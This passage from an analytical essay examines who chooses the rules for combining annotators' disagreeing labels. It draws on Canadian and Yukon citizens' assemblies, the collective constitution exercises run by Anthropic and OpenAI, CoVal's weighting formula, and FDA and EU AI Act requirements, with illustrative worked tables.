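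In the second referendum, in 2009, support for the proposal fell to 39.09%, although the government had promised public money for campaigns on both sides and a map of the new districts. This is evidence against the view that the proposal would have passed if voters had been better informed. However, the elections of 1996 and 2001 were further in the past by then, and an organised campaign for one side may persuade people without informing them.

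The gap between assembly and public support was even wider in Ontario. *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Rose, 2007) describes how 103 citizens cast their final vote in April 2007, eight months after they started. About 92% of those voting backed the mixed system, but only 36.82% of voters did in the October referendum.

Part of the gap probably arose because members had months to get used to a new idea, while many voters first saw it on a ballot paper. Part of it may also reflect who took part, since people who give up a year of weekends to study voting systems are unusual. Lang found that British Columbia's members liked learning and were already active in their communities. They may also have been more fed up with political parties than most people. An assembly's decision is therefore only a rough guide to what the whole public would decide with the same information.

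The two assemblies also disagreed. British Columbia's chose STV over the mixed system by four to one, and Ontario's then recommended the mixed system. The provinces differ, so both assemblies may have chosen well, but their disagreement is another reason to doubt that one assembly can discover the rule that informed citizens would want.

### A yes vote that changed nothing

Yukon's voting system did not change even though the public agreed with the citizens' assembly. The Yukon Legislative Assembly's *Duties of the Chair of the Yukon Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (2024) required members, if they wanted a different system, to recommend only one and describe it in detail by the end of October 2024. They chose ranked voting, and the government held a non-binding plebiscite with a 50% threshold alongside the November 2025 election.

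In the unofficial count, 10,186 of 18,130 voters said yes. Jonathan Rose, the Yukon assembly's former academic director, called this "important validation of a citizens' assembly's work" (quoted in Queen's University, *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote*, 2025). But on the same day, the Yukon Party won 14 of the 21 seats under the old system. Its leader, Currie Dixon, told reporters that electoral reform was "not something we should be prioritizing" (The Canadian Press, *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote*, 2025).

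More people had voted for ranked voting than for Dixon's party, which received 9,798 votes (Elections Yukon, *2025 General Election Official Results*, 2025). In April 2026, 15 former members of the assembly urged Dixon to reconsider. Anderson, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) told him in *Support for Implementing Ranked Balloting in Elections* that parties shouldn't choose the voting system. The highlights listed in the Government of Yukon's *Fall sitting of Yukon Legislative Assembly concludes* (2026) cover firearms, tenancies and firefighters' health, but not elections.

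The requirements for adoption mattered as much as public opinion. British Columbia's 57.69% fell short of its threshold, while Yukon's 56.2% met a lower one. In both places, politicians who had won under the old rule set the conditions for replacing it. A platform that picked its own label rule is in a similar position, so an assembly needs a commitment about what will happen to its decision before that decision is known.

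### How label rules differ from voting rules

Members of the Canadian assemblies knew what it was like to vote, which let them challenge the lecturers on what "stable government" means. Few people have worked as annotators, and many don't know the job exists. But plenty of people have read abuse online or had a comment removed, so they know something about the results of a label rule even if they have never seen the rule.

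Elections are also rare, and their results are public. British Columbians could tell that something had gone wrong in 1996 by comparing votes with seats. But someone whose comment disappears can't tell whether the cause was the label rule, the decision threshold or a mistake by the model. To give people comparable information about label rules, a public body would have to order regular tests and publish the results.

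Cost is another difference. British Columbia's assembly had a budget of C$5.5 million, or about C$34,000 per member. That is reasonable for a voting system that may last for decades, but not for a label rule that a developer might replace next year. Yukon's four-weekend assembly is a more realistic model, but even that would make sense only for a rule that covers many systems or one very large platform.

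Label rules are easier to test than voting rules because experts can apply them to answers that annotators have already given. Nobody can find out exactly how the 2001 election would have gone under STV, because parties would have run different candidates and people would have voted differently. Annotators have less reason than voters to answer tactically, as long as their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with the majority.

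### What assemblies on AI have discussed

Assemblies on AI have mostly dealt with much broader questions. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss university held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered. They then drew 40 of the volunteers at random, with weights to match the population's age, sex, education and politics. The members met for four days over two weekends.

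They could raise any issue. They identified eight clusters, cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals, by the report's count. These include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, and a label certifying that a person made a work. None of the 20 proposals concerns how developers combine annotators' answers. Two come closest. One is a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI, which affects what goes into training data. The other is an independent body to audit systems for ethical compliance, which could in principle examine label aggregation rules.

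This suggests that an assembly with an open agenda won't take up label rules on its own, so an organiser who wants a usable rule has to ask for one. It doesn't show that the members couldn't have handled a label rule, because nobody asked them about one. British Columbia's assembly spent most of a year on a single question and produced a system detailed enough to put into law, while the Swiss assembly covered five large issues in four days and produced general aims.

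The Swiss survey offers some evidence about who should convene an assembly. Among respondents, 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and the survey came from a university, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a platform shouldn't convene an assembly on its own label rule.

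More recent proposals are broader still. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, seeks to make community assemblies central to international AI governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. These assemblies would address questions about society's aims and leave the choice of label rules to developers.

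### An illustrative mandate for one label rule

The following mandate is hypothetical, and the figures for its options are invented. In it, a regulator convenes 100 randomly selected people for four weekends to set a rule for one large platform.

Members answer the question "When annotators disagree about whether a comment aimed at a group is toxic, how should the platform combine the answers of people in that group with everyone else's?" As in Yukon, they have to recommend exactly one rule and describe it in detail. They may add their own options, or decide that the platform shouldn't remove such comments automatically. The mandate also covers the threshold for removal, so that the platform can't undo the rule by changing the threshold.

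Members spend the first weekend on values, before they see any rules. They then hear from people who have been targets of abuse, people whose comments the platform wrongly removed, and the platform's own moderators and engineers. On the third weekend, experts show them what four rules would do to 1,000 comments aimed at group B. Seven annotators from group A and three from group B have read each comment.

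| Who calls the comment toxic | Comments | Majority vote | Equal weight per group | Majority vote, or all of group B | Any four annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| All ten | 70 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| One from A, three from B | 60 | not toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Six from A, none from B | 40 | toxic | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
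| Three from A, one from B | 130 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | toxic |
| Total labelled "toxic" | | 110 | 130 | 170 | 300 |

Equal weight produces only 20 more toxic labels than majority vote, but it changes 100 labels. 60 comments become "toxic" and 40 become "not toxic". Those 40 might include slurs that group B has reclaimed. The third rule also protects group B by labeling the same 60 comments toxic, but it lets outsiders' objections remove the other 40. The fourth nearly triples the number of toxic labels, mostly because of comments that divide both groups. Members would read a random sample from each row before deciding which of these changes they want.

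The detailed description matters most for the third rule. Like the product rule's veto, this rule gets weaker as group B gains annotators. If each annotator has a 90% chance of objecting to a certain insult, three will all object 73% of the time, but ten only 35%. Members could fix the number of annotators or replace "all" with a share such as 80%.

Members vote on each pair of rules, and the rule that beats all the others wins. In a single vote among all four rules, the majority-vote rule could win with 40 of 100 votes if the other 60 members split evenly between the three alternatives, even if all 60 liked it least. If no rule beats all the others, members discuss the leading ones and vote again. If that vote also produces no winner, the existing rule stays.

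The regulator also publishes how members from the groups most often targeted by abuse voted. If most of them opposed the winning rule, the regulator must review it and give written reasons for its final decision, so these members can trigger a review but cannot veto the rule. No decision rule is entirely neutral, which is the point of the regress objection, so the mandate fixes this one before anyone knows which option it will favour.

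If the regulator doesn't have to step in, the assembly's choice is binding. The platform has six months to apply the rule and can refuse only if it shows the regulator that the rule is unlawful or can't be built. There is no referendum, because a vote among millions of people who have never heard of label aggregation would probably measure little more than their trust in the assembly. The drawback is that the wider public never approves the rule directly, which makes it more important that the regulator answers to an elected government.

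The rule expires after 18 months unless a new assembly renews it. Yukon's Special Committee on Electoral Reform (2023) made a similar recommendation for voting systems, with one public vote before any change and another after a trial period. Half the members of the new assembly come from the old one. The new assembly compares the experts' forecast (60 labels changed one way and 40 the other, if the old assembly chose equal weight) with what happened on the platform, and reads a fresh sample of the affected comments. If the platform replaces its classifier before the rule expires, it has to repeat the test and publish the results within a month.

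## Collective constitution exercises and the aggregation rules inside them

A collective constitution exercise reaches more people than an assembly and asks much less of each of them. The organisers need an aggregation rule to turn participants' votes on the proposed principles into a document. In the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI have run, the organisers chose this rule themselves, while the public supplied the content.

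The participants voted on principles instead of labelling comments, but the principles affect labels fairly directly. In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a grader model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices replace annotators' preferences, so whoever selects the principles influences a very large number of labels.

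### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow matching by race.

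Participants were also screened, and qualified only if they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less familiarity with AI than the screening required, so many of the people who knew least about AI had no say.

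The exercise used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people short statements one at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that couldn't be met through a constitution, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements. The organisers selected the ones with the broadest support, merged those that overlapped and reworded the results as instructions to the grader, producing 75 principles.

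Merging duplicate principles also changed how much weight ideas received, because an idea that appears in several principles influences training more often. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, says that the team debated keeping duplicates, which in some sense would have preserved majority opinion better. The team merged them so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, which served as the comparison, often repeats itself and uses the word "harmless" six times. It therefore stressed some ideas more than others, while the public constitution mostly mentioned each idea once.

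### How group-aware consensus scores a statement

Polis places people with similar voting records close together on a map and divides them into opinion groups. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly, which was two in this exercise. Huang and colleagues' chart shows groups of 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094 instead of 1,002. Anthropic notes that its version of the chart uses data from before the organisers removed invalid participants, which probably explains the difference.

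Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the makers of Polis, the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

The organisers included statements that scored at least 0.723. The table shows how three imaginary statements would have done with groups of these sizes.

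| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% agree | 70% agree | 89% | 0.70 | No |
| 2 | 74% agree | 100% agree | 83% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 3 | 80% agree, 20% pass | 80% agree, 20% pass | 80% | 0.64 | No |

Statement 2 is included with less overall support than statement 1 because the two groups count equally despite their different sizes. This gives each member of the smaller group roughly 1.8 times the influence of a member of the larger one. The participants didn't choose this minority weighting.

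Statement 3 fails although nobody disagrees with it. The score divides the number of people who agree by the number who voted, so "Pass / Unsure" lowers a statement's score as much as "Disagree" does, even when someone passes because they don't understand the statement.

The Computational Democracy Project also suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a few early votes don't produce extreme scores. If a group has only three voters and they all disagree, its agreement rate becomes 1 ÷ 5 = 20% instead of zero. With 300 such voters, it becomes 0.3%. Applied to annotators, this would weaken the veto that the plain product gives to very small groups.

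### A cut-off taken from the company's constitution

Huang and colleagues chose the 0.723 cutoff to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not because of a view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then worked down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas from the public too. The last statement included scored 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar because they knew the training method worked with a constitution of that length and density. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it means that if Anthropic's employees had written a shorter constitution, public statements would have needed more agreement to be included.

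With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach 0.723. With three it needs about 90%, and with five about 94%. The organisers could have offset this by lowering the cut-off until they again had 95 ideas. But the number of groups also changes the ranking. For example, a statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, while one with 80% in the larger group and 95% in the smaller scores 0.76 and ranks higher. If the larger group is split into two equal halves, with 100% and 60% support for the second statement, that statement's score falls to 1 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The first statement, if its support is 86% in every group, falls only to 0.64 and now ranks higher, even though no one has changed their vote.

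The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The software uses a statistical test to choose the number of groups, but this is still a value judgment because it determines which groups' support a principle needs.

The scores are also less exact than their three decimal places imply. The 275 remaining statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, with about 49 of those from the smaller group. If 85% of those 49 people agree, the sampling error is around five percentage points, enough to move a statement across the cut-off.

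Huang and colleagues mention that, instead of applying a cut-off, the organisers could have kept every statement and used its score to decide how often training drew on it. This would be equivalent to a soft label. A cut-off is closer to a hard label, since it excludes a statement scoring 0.72 but treats one scoring 0.73 the same as one scoring 0.96.

### Minorities that are not opinion groups

Group-aware consensus protects groups of people who vote alike, which may not be the groups that an assembly on toxic comments would worry about. Suppose a tenth of participants belong to a group that often suffers abuse and are spread evenly across the two opinion groups. If all of them reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, agreement is 90% in each opinion group and the score is 0.81, which is easily high enough for the statement to be included.

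Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that anyone spoke for a whole group. They accept that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented.

The score can also block a principle meant to help minorities. One of the organisers' 21 starting statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but nothing like it appears among the 75 principles. The paper's appendix on rejected statements gives only a few examples, not including this one, so it is unclear whether the statement lacked support overall or divided the two groups. The appendix does list two statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Starting statements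 about historical injustice, free speech and support for democracy are also missing from the final document.

The principles that passed include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". Steingrüber and Baum's worry about a lowest common denominator seems justified here. But the rule didn't exclude every principle that favours a minority. The public constitution includes a principle that the AI should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which the company's version doesn't specifically mention. Such a principle can pass if neither opinion group objects to it.

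Leaving out a disputed principle is also easier than leaving out a disputed label. In the example of the ten annotators, "toxic" would score 1/7 × 3/3 = 0.14 and "not toxic" would score 6/7 × 0 = 0. Both scores are far below 0.723, but a platform would still have to keep the comment up or take it down. If the platform used this rule with a cut-off, its default would decide the very comments that divide the groups.

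Other voting rules would give minorities a share of the document instead of a veto. Bachmann and colleagues observe that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees and does not use established results from social choice theory. They would treat selecting a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose a set of candidates together. Under a proportional rule, a group with 35% of the participants could secure about a third of the 95 ideas, including some that the other group disliked. However, the document might then contradict itself. Huang and colleagues already left the model to handle conflicts between principles, and a proportional constitution would probably contain many more such conflicts.

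### A different platform could pick a different winner

Anthropic's choice of platform also determined the aggregation formula. Anthropic says the team chose Polis because both organisations had worked with it before. The team considered other platforms, including Remesh and All Our Ideas, but didn't compare them systematically. It built a prototype with All Our Ideas but abandoned it at the last minute.

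*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Organisers usually name the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. In this example, 60 out of 100 people approve of each statement.

| Statement | Approval in a group of 70 | Approval in a group of 30 | Polis score (product) | Remesh score (lowest rate) |
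|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 42 people (60%) | 18 people (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Y | 30 people (43%) | 30 people (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis ranks Y first and Remesh ranks X first. Blair and colleagues explain that Remesh rewards equal approval rates, while Polis rewards equal numbers of approvers, which creates the most pairs of people who agree across the divide. Both are reasonable ideas of common ground. Everyone in the smaller group approves of Y, but most of the larger group does not, so people could well disagree about whether it should win.

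Their main criticism is that both platforms rely on a single division of the participants. They propose dividing participants by each of the other statements in turn. For example, to score a statement about free speech, the software would separate people who approve of a statement on privacy from those who don't, and check how the free speech statement does in each group. It would repeat this for all the other statements and average the results. One version amounts to taking every pair of people who approve of a statement and adding up how often they disagree about everything else, so a statement scores highly if many people who otherwise have little in common approve of it.

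This removes the need to choose how many groups to have, and Blair and colleagues found that missing votes affected their scores much less than the Polis score. Organisers still have influence, though, because the method averages over statements. Ten similar statements about free speech would give a division on that topic ten times the weight of a division over a single statement about disability, so moderators who removed duplicates would be adjusting the aggregation rule.

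### The model trained on the public's principles

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues found that the models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes.

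These models are very old, and none of the tests measured how faithfully either one followed its constitution. The experiment shows that a company could train a model on a public constitution without making it noticeably worse, but it is weaker evidence that the participants got the behaviour they voted for.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec.

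The main result was that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that OpenAI had told to rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec is open to interpretation, that a different model might rank the replies differently, and that this model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its rankings. The 80% agreement may therefore partly reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

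An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If nine-tenths of participants agreed with the ranker 85% of the time and the remaining tenth agreed 35% of the time, the average would be 80%. OpenAI found less agreement on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a model suggested amendments, tested whether they brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings, and kept those that did. If this test averages over everyone's rankings, it favours amendments that please the majority. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up subtleties the automated version missed, such as what people wanted when a user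 hinted at suicide. But this version depends heavily on one person's reading and would be hard to use with many more participants.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the document's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that developers and users can't override.

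OpenAI acknowledges that this process has so many automated parts that it may not provide enough legitimacy, and that it never checked the final proposals with the participants. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement for future research, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in label rules.

### The fourth root in CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement more directly, using data from the same OpenAI study. Participants ranked replies and also rated six criteria for a good reply to each prompt, from −10 (strongly avoid) to 10 (strongly want). They could also write their own criteria. This is much closer to annotation than voting on general principles is, because each criterion concerns a particular prompt and the ratings produce a score for each reply.

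A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total that any reply could reach. Hitzig and colleagues wanted criteria with more raters to count for more, but with each additional rater adding less. The table compares their rule with three others.

| Rule | One person rates it 10 | Sixteen people rate it 6 | Ten people rate it 8 and six rate it −8 |
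|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Average × fourth root of raters (CoVal) | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Average × square root of raters | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Sum of ratings | 10 | 96 | 32 |

Under CoVal's rule, a criterion that sixteen people care about a fair amount only just outweighs one that a single person rates at the top of the scale. Adding up the ratings would instead give these criteria weights of 96 and 10. At the same average rating, a criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to double its weight under CoVal's rule. A developer who adjusts the exponent on the number of raters is deciding how much that number should count relative to how strongly each person feels, which is one of the main questions in minority weighting.

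The rule especially favors criteria that participants wrote themselves. Only the author rated each of these, because nobody else saw them, so an author who gives their own idea a 10 can't be outvoted and can do the same with a second idea. Prompts had 15.4 criteria on average after cleaning. If six of those were the ready-made ones, about nine had a single rater. Nine such criteria rated 8 by their authors would have a combined weight of 72, the same as six criteria that sixteen people each rated 6.

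This gives individuals a voice that majority vote would deny them, and some may have noticed something important that everyone else missed. But it gives more influence to people who write a lot and give extreme ratings, whether or not they belong to a group with more at stake. A fairer test of a new criterion would be to show it to other participants, as Polis does.

The scoring rule applies to the full version of the dataset, which is comparable to keeping every annotator's answer. The core version is comparable to keeping a single label. To produce it, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four mutually compatible ones per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings and weighting them equally.

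The core version can omit disagreements that the full version records. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection to discrimination and to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The core version contains neither criterion. It asks the model to warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business benefits of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. Most people could probably accept that list, but it leaves out the disagreement about whether a chatbot should moralise. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

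In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs of replies the same way, and each matched the crowd's order for about three-quarters of pairs. This suggests that the choice between them often makes little practical difference. However, each set of three replies consisted of the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, so the replies probably contained little for a minority to object to. The researchers also calculated the crowd's order by averaging each reply's position in people's rankings, which is equivalent to the Borda count. A rule designed to give a minority more weight could score worse on this test because it worked as intended.

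Hitzig and colleagues write that there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences", and they released the raw ratings partly so that others could try methods other than their own formula. This opens the rule to scrutiny, though mainly by researchers who can recalculate the scores.

### Democratic content, undemocratic rules

OpenAI's exercise on the Model Spec belongs at level 1 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democracy levels, alongside Collective Constitutional AI, because staff decided which proposals to adopt. CoVal is harder to place because Hitzig and colleagues describe it mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, so participants weren't making a decision that anyone had promised to carry out.

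These ratings apply to the content. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, the scale does not specify which decisions should be democratic, so one can also apply it to the choice of aggregation rule. All three exercises are then at level 0, since the organisers alone chose the rule. A company could move its content to level 3 by giving up its veto and still keep much control through the formula, the cut-off and the number of groups.

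The companies' more recent accounts also concern content. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Public exercises are one of several sources of feedback. Anthropic has been asking philosophers, clergy, lawyers, psychologists and civic leaders for their views on questions including what Claude's constitution should contain. This is consultation, and the people consulted are not a cross-section of the public, though they may well improve the document.

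### Whether participants could have chosen

Participants couldn't easily have chosen the aggregation rule at the start of the Anthropic exercise. The opinion groups didn't exist until people had voted, and the pilots suggest that some would have struggled with an abstract question about combining votes. Choosing the rule in a second stage would have made more sense. The organisers could have drawn up three constitutions from the same votes, one by overall approval, one by group-aware consensus and one by the lowest approval rate, and shown participants only the principles that differed.

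OpenAI's follow-up study suggests that a second stage is feasible, since 685 of the original participants came back. They ranked new replies, but OpenAI could also have asked them whether sixteen moderate ratings should outweigh one extreme rating, and by how much.

People might pick whichever rule lets in the principles they already like. To reduce this problem, organisers could first show participants only the levels of support, without the text. Participants would decide whether a statement with 100% and 70% support in two groups deserves inclusion more than one with 74% and 100%. Moore and colleagues' participants made similar choices about health policies and mostly preferred the option with the higher product. Organisers could then reveal the principles and let people reconsider, because numbers alone don't show how much harm a principle might do or prevent.

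The cut-off is simpler to put to a vote. Each participant could say what share of every group must agree for a principle to be included, and the organisers could use the median answer. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for choosing thresholds because they limit the influence of extreme answers and tactical voting. With two groups and a median answer of 75%, the cut-off would be 0.56 instead of 0.723. More than half of the 275 statements would have qualified, since the median score was 0.70. Anthropic might have had trouble training on such a long document, so participants would need to know about that limit before answering.

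Organisers may have good reasons to set the aggregation rule themselves in a first experiment. Anthropic wanted to compare two models whose constitutions were about the same length, which would have been harder if participants had chosen the cut-off. This reason applies to research, but it is much less persuasive for a deployed system whose makers say the public helped write its rules.

Even if participants choose the rule, it might not determine how the model behaves. Anthropic recalls that early versions of both models apologised for harmful remarks when a user had only typed "hey", because the harmlessness training data was weighted too heavily. Engineers fixed this by reducing its weight, and found that such weights mattered far more than they had expected. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour so that they can connect abstract principles to results.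 Organisers could do this again after training, using prompts on which the candidate rules lead to different answers, and ask voters whether the model does what they meant.

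## Rules set by regulators and standards bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose the aggregation rules in their exercises because no regulator had set one. In medicine, regulators have long dealt with clinicians who disagree about the same scan, and the European Union and China have begun to regulate how developers label data for AI. Most of these rules require developers to explain how they combine labels but let them choose the method. The medical rules apply to toxicity labels only by analogy.

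### How clinicians' readings become a reference standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell medical devices in the United States, including software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. To test such software, the maker has to know which scans show disease. This information, which the FDA calls the reference standard, may come from a biopsy, a laboratory test or a later examination, or sometimes from clinicians who read the same images. The FDA calls these clinicians "truthers", and they do much the same job as annotators.

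The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends that device makers report the number, qualifications and experience of their truthers (the experts who decide the correct label for each scan), and the instructions they were given. If there were several truthers, the maker should describe how it combined their interpretations and handled inconsistencies. The FDA doesn't name a preferred rule, so a maker could propose majority vote, let a senior radiologist settle disagreements, or count a scan as positive if anyone sees disease.

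The guidance does include some safeguards. Truthers shouldn't also serve as readers in the main test, since readers scored against their own opinions would look too accurate. Makers should describe how they define the truth in the study's statistical plan, and the FDA stresses the value of fixing that plan in advance. Where appropriate, the margins of error should also reflect "truth variability", the uncertainty caused by disagreement among truthers. This keeps some of the information that a hard label discards.

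The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that covers AI devices more broadly, asks for more detail. Makers should say whether the clinicians could see each other's answers, measure how much they disagreed, assess whether that much disagreement is normal for the task, and explain how unclear cases are handled. For data annotation, the FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions and that makers describe how they resolve disagreements.

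Neither document is binding, and the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. But the regulation behind the detection guidance is binding. It requires makers of certain image analysers to describe in detail the test methods they specified in advance, and to show that the software improves clinicians' performance.

### Three readers and one device

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. Both depend on the rule for combining the readings of the truthers, the experts who determine which cases are diseased. Suppose three radiologists look for lung nodules in 200 scans, and the maker runs its software on the same scans.

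| Radiologists who see a nodule | Scans | Scans the software flags |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 40 | 38 |
| Two | 20 | 14 |
| One | 40 | 12 |
| None | 100 | 6 |

When three radiologists read a scan, the maker can count it as positive if at least one sees a nodule, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

| Rule | Positive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 100 | 64 ÷ 100 = 64% | 94 ÷ 100 = 94% |
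| Two of three | 60 | 52 ÷ 60 = 87% | 122 ÷ 140 = 87% |
| All three | 40 | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% | 128 ÷ 160 = 80% |

The software flags the same 70 scans every time. Its sensitivity rises from 64% to 95% because the nodules that all three radiologists see are mostly the obvious ones, which the software also finds. If a regulator required at least 85% on both measures, the software would pass only under the two-of-three rule. A maker who chose the rule after seeing these results could choose that one in order to pass, which is a good reason to make everyone commit to a rule beforehand.

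The FDA's usual test reduces this problem somewhat, because it compares clinicians who use the software with clinicians who don't, scoring both against the same reference standard. But the rule can still affect the comparison. If the software mainly helps clinicians find faint nodules that only one truther noticed, the all-three rule would count those finds as false alarms.

### When disagreement is about a fact

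Whether a patient has a nodule is a question of fact, and a biopsy or later scan can often show which radiologist was right. With enough follow-up, a regulator could measure how often radiologists err and work out how each aggregation rule affects the labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans contain a nodule, and that each radiologist independently misses 20% of the nodules and reports a nodule in 10% of the scans without one.

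| Rule | Nodules the labels miss | Healthy scans labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 244 |
| Two of three | 10 | 25 |
| All three | 49 | 1 |

The two-of-three rule produces the fewest errors overall. But if the labels will train software, and missing a nodule is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, the any-one rule does less harm. The choice involves values even here, but the facts narrow it a great deal because everyone can agree on the numbers in the table and argue only about how to weigh them.

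Drawing up the same table for toxicity would require first deciding whose answers are correct. Four of the ten annotators called the comment toxic, and learning more about the comment may not show that either side made a mistake. The FDA's advice on documentation and independent work would still apply to those annotators, but its advice to check whether disagreement is within "commonly accepted standards" would not, because there is no accepted amount of disagreement about what counts as an insult.

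The contrast is partial. Clinicians also disagree about how severe a condition is or exactly where a lesion ends, and the answers may depend partly on convention. Some disagreements about comments arise because annotators misread them. But a regulator that copied the entire medical approach would treat group B's objections as possible measurement errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page with the amended text, lists what this covers, including design choices and steps "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". "Aggregation" probably means combining data of any kind. Developers who merge several people's labels would have to do it with care, but the article doesn't specify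 whether to use majority vote.

The same list includes assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which could be more useful. If three managers rate a job applicant and a developer stores only the majority verdict, the developer has assumed that the verdict measures the applicant's ability rather than the managers' tastes. An auditor could ask the developer to defend that assumption.

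Article 10 also requires data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The representativeness requirement mainly concerns the people a system will be used on. A hiring tool might meet it with applications from a cross-section of the workforce, even if three managers from the same office labelled them all. The FDA's draft similarly suggests that makers might collect data from at least three geographically diverse US sites so that the patients are representative, but the information it calls for about annotators is their expertise and training. Neither text gives any particular weight to a minority of annotators.

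VDE, a German engineering association, notes that Annex IV of the Act requires documentation of labelling and cleaning procedures. This documentation is meant to let national authorities and certifying bodies check that a system complies, and an applicant rejected by the system may never see it.

High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit decisions, and AI in some products, such as medical devices. A classifier that removes rude comments isn't on the list, so Article 10 probably wouldn't apply to the ten annotators' work. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to assess risks, reduce them and undergo audits. The European Union treats these duties as the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms. An audit might show that a label rule consistently fails one group, but the duties don't require platforms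 to use any particular rule.

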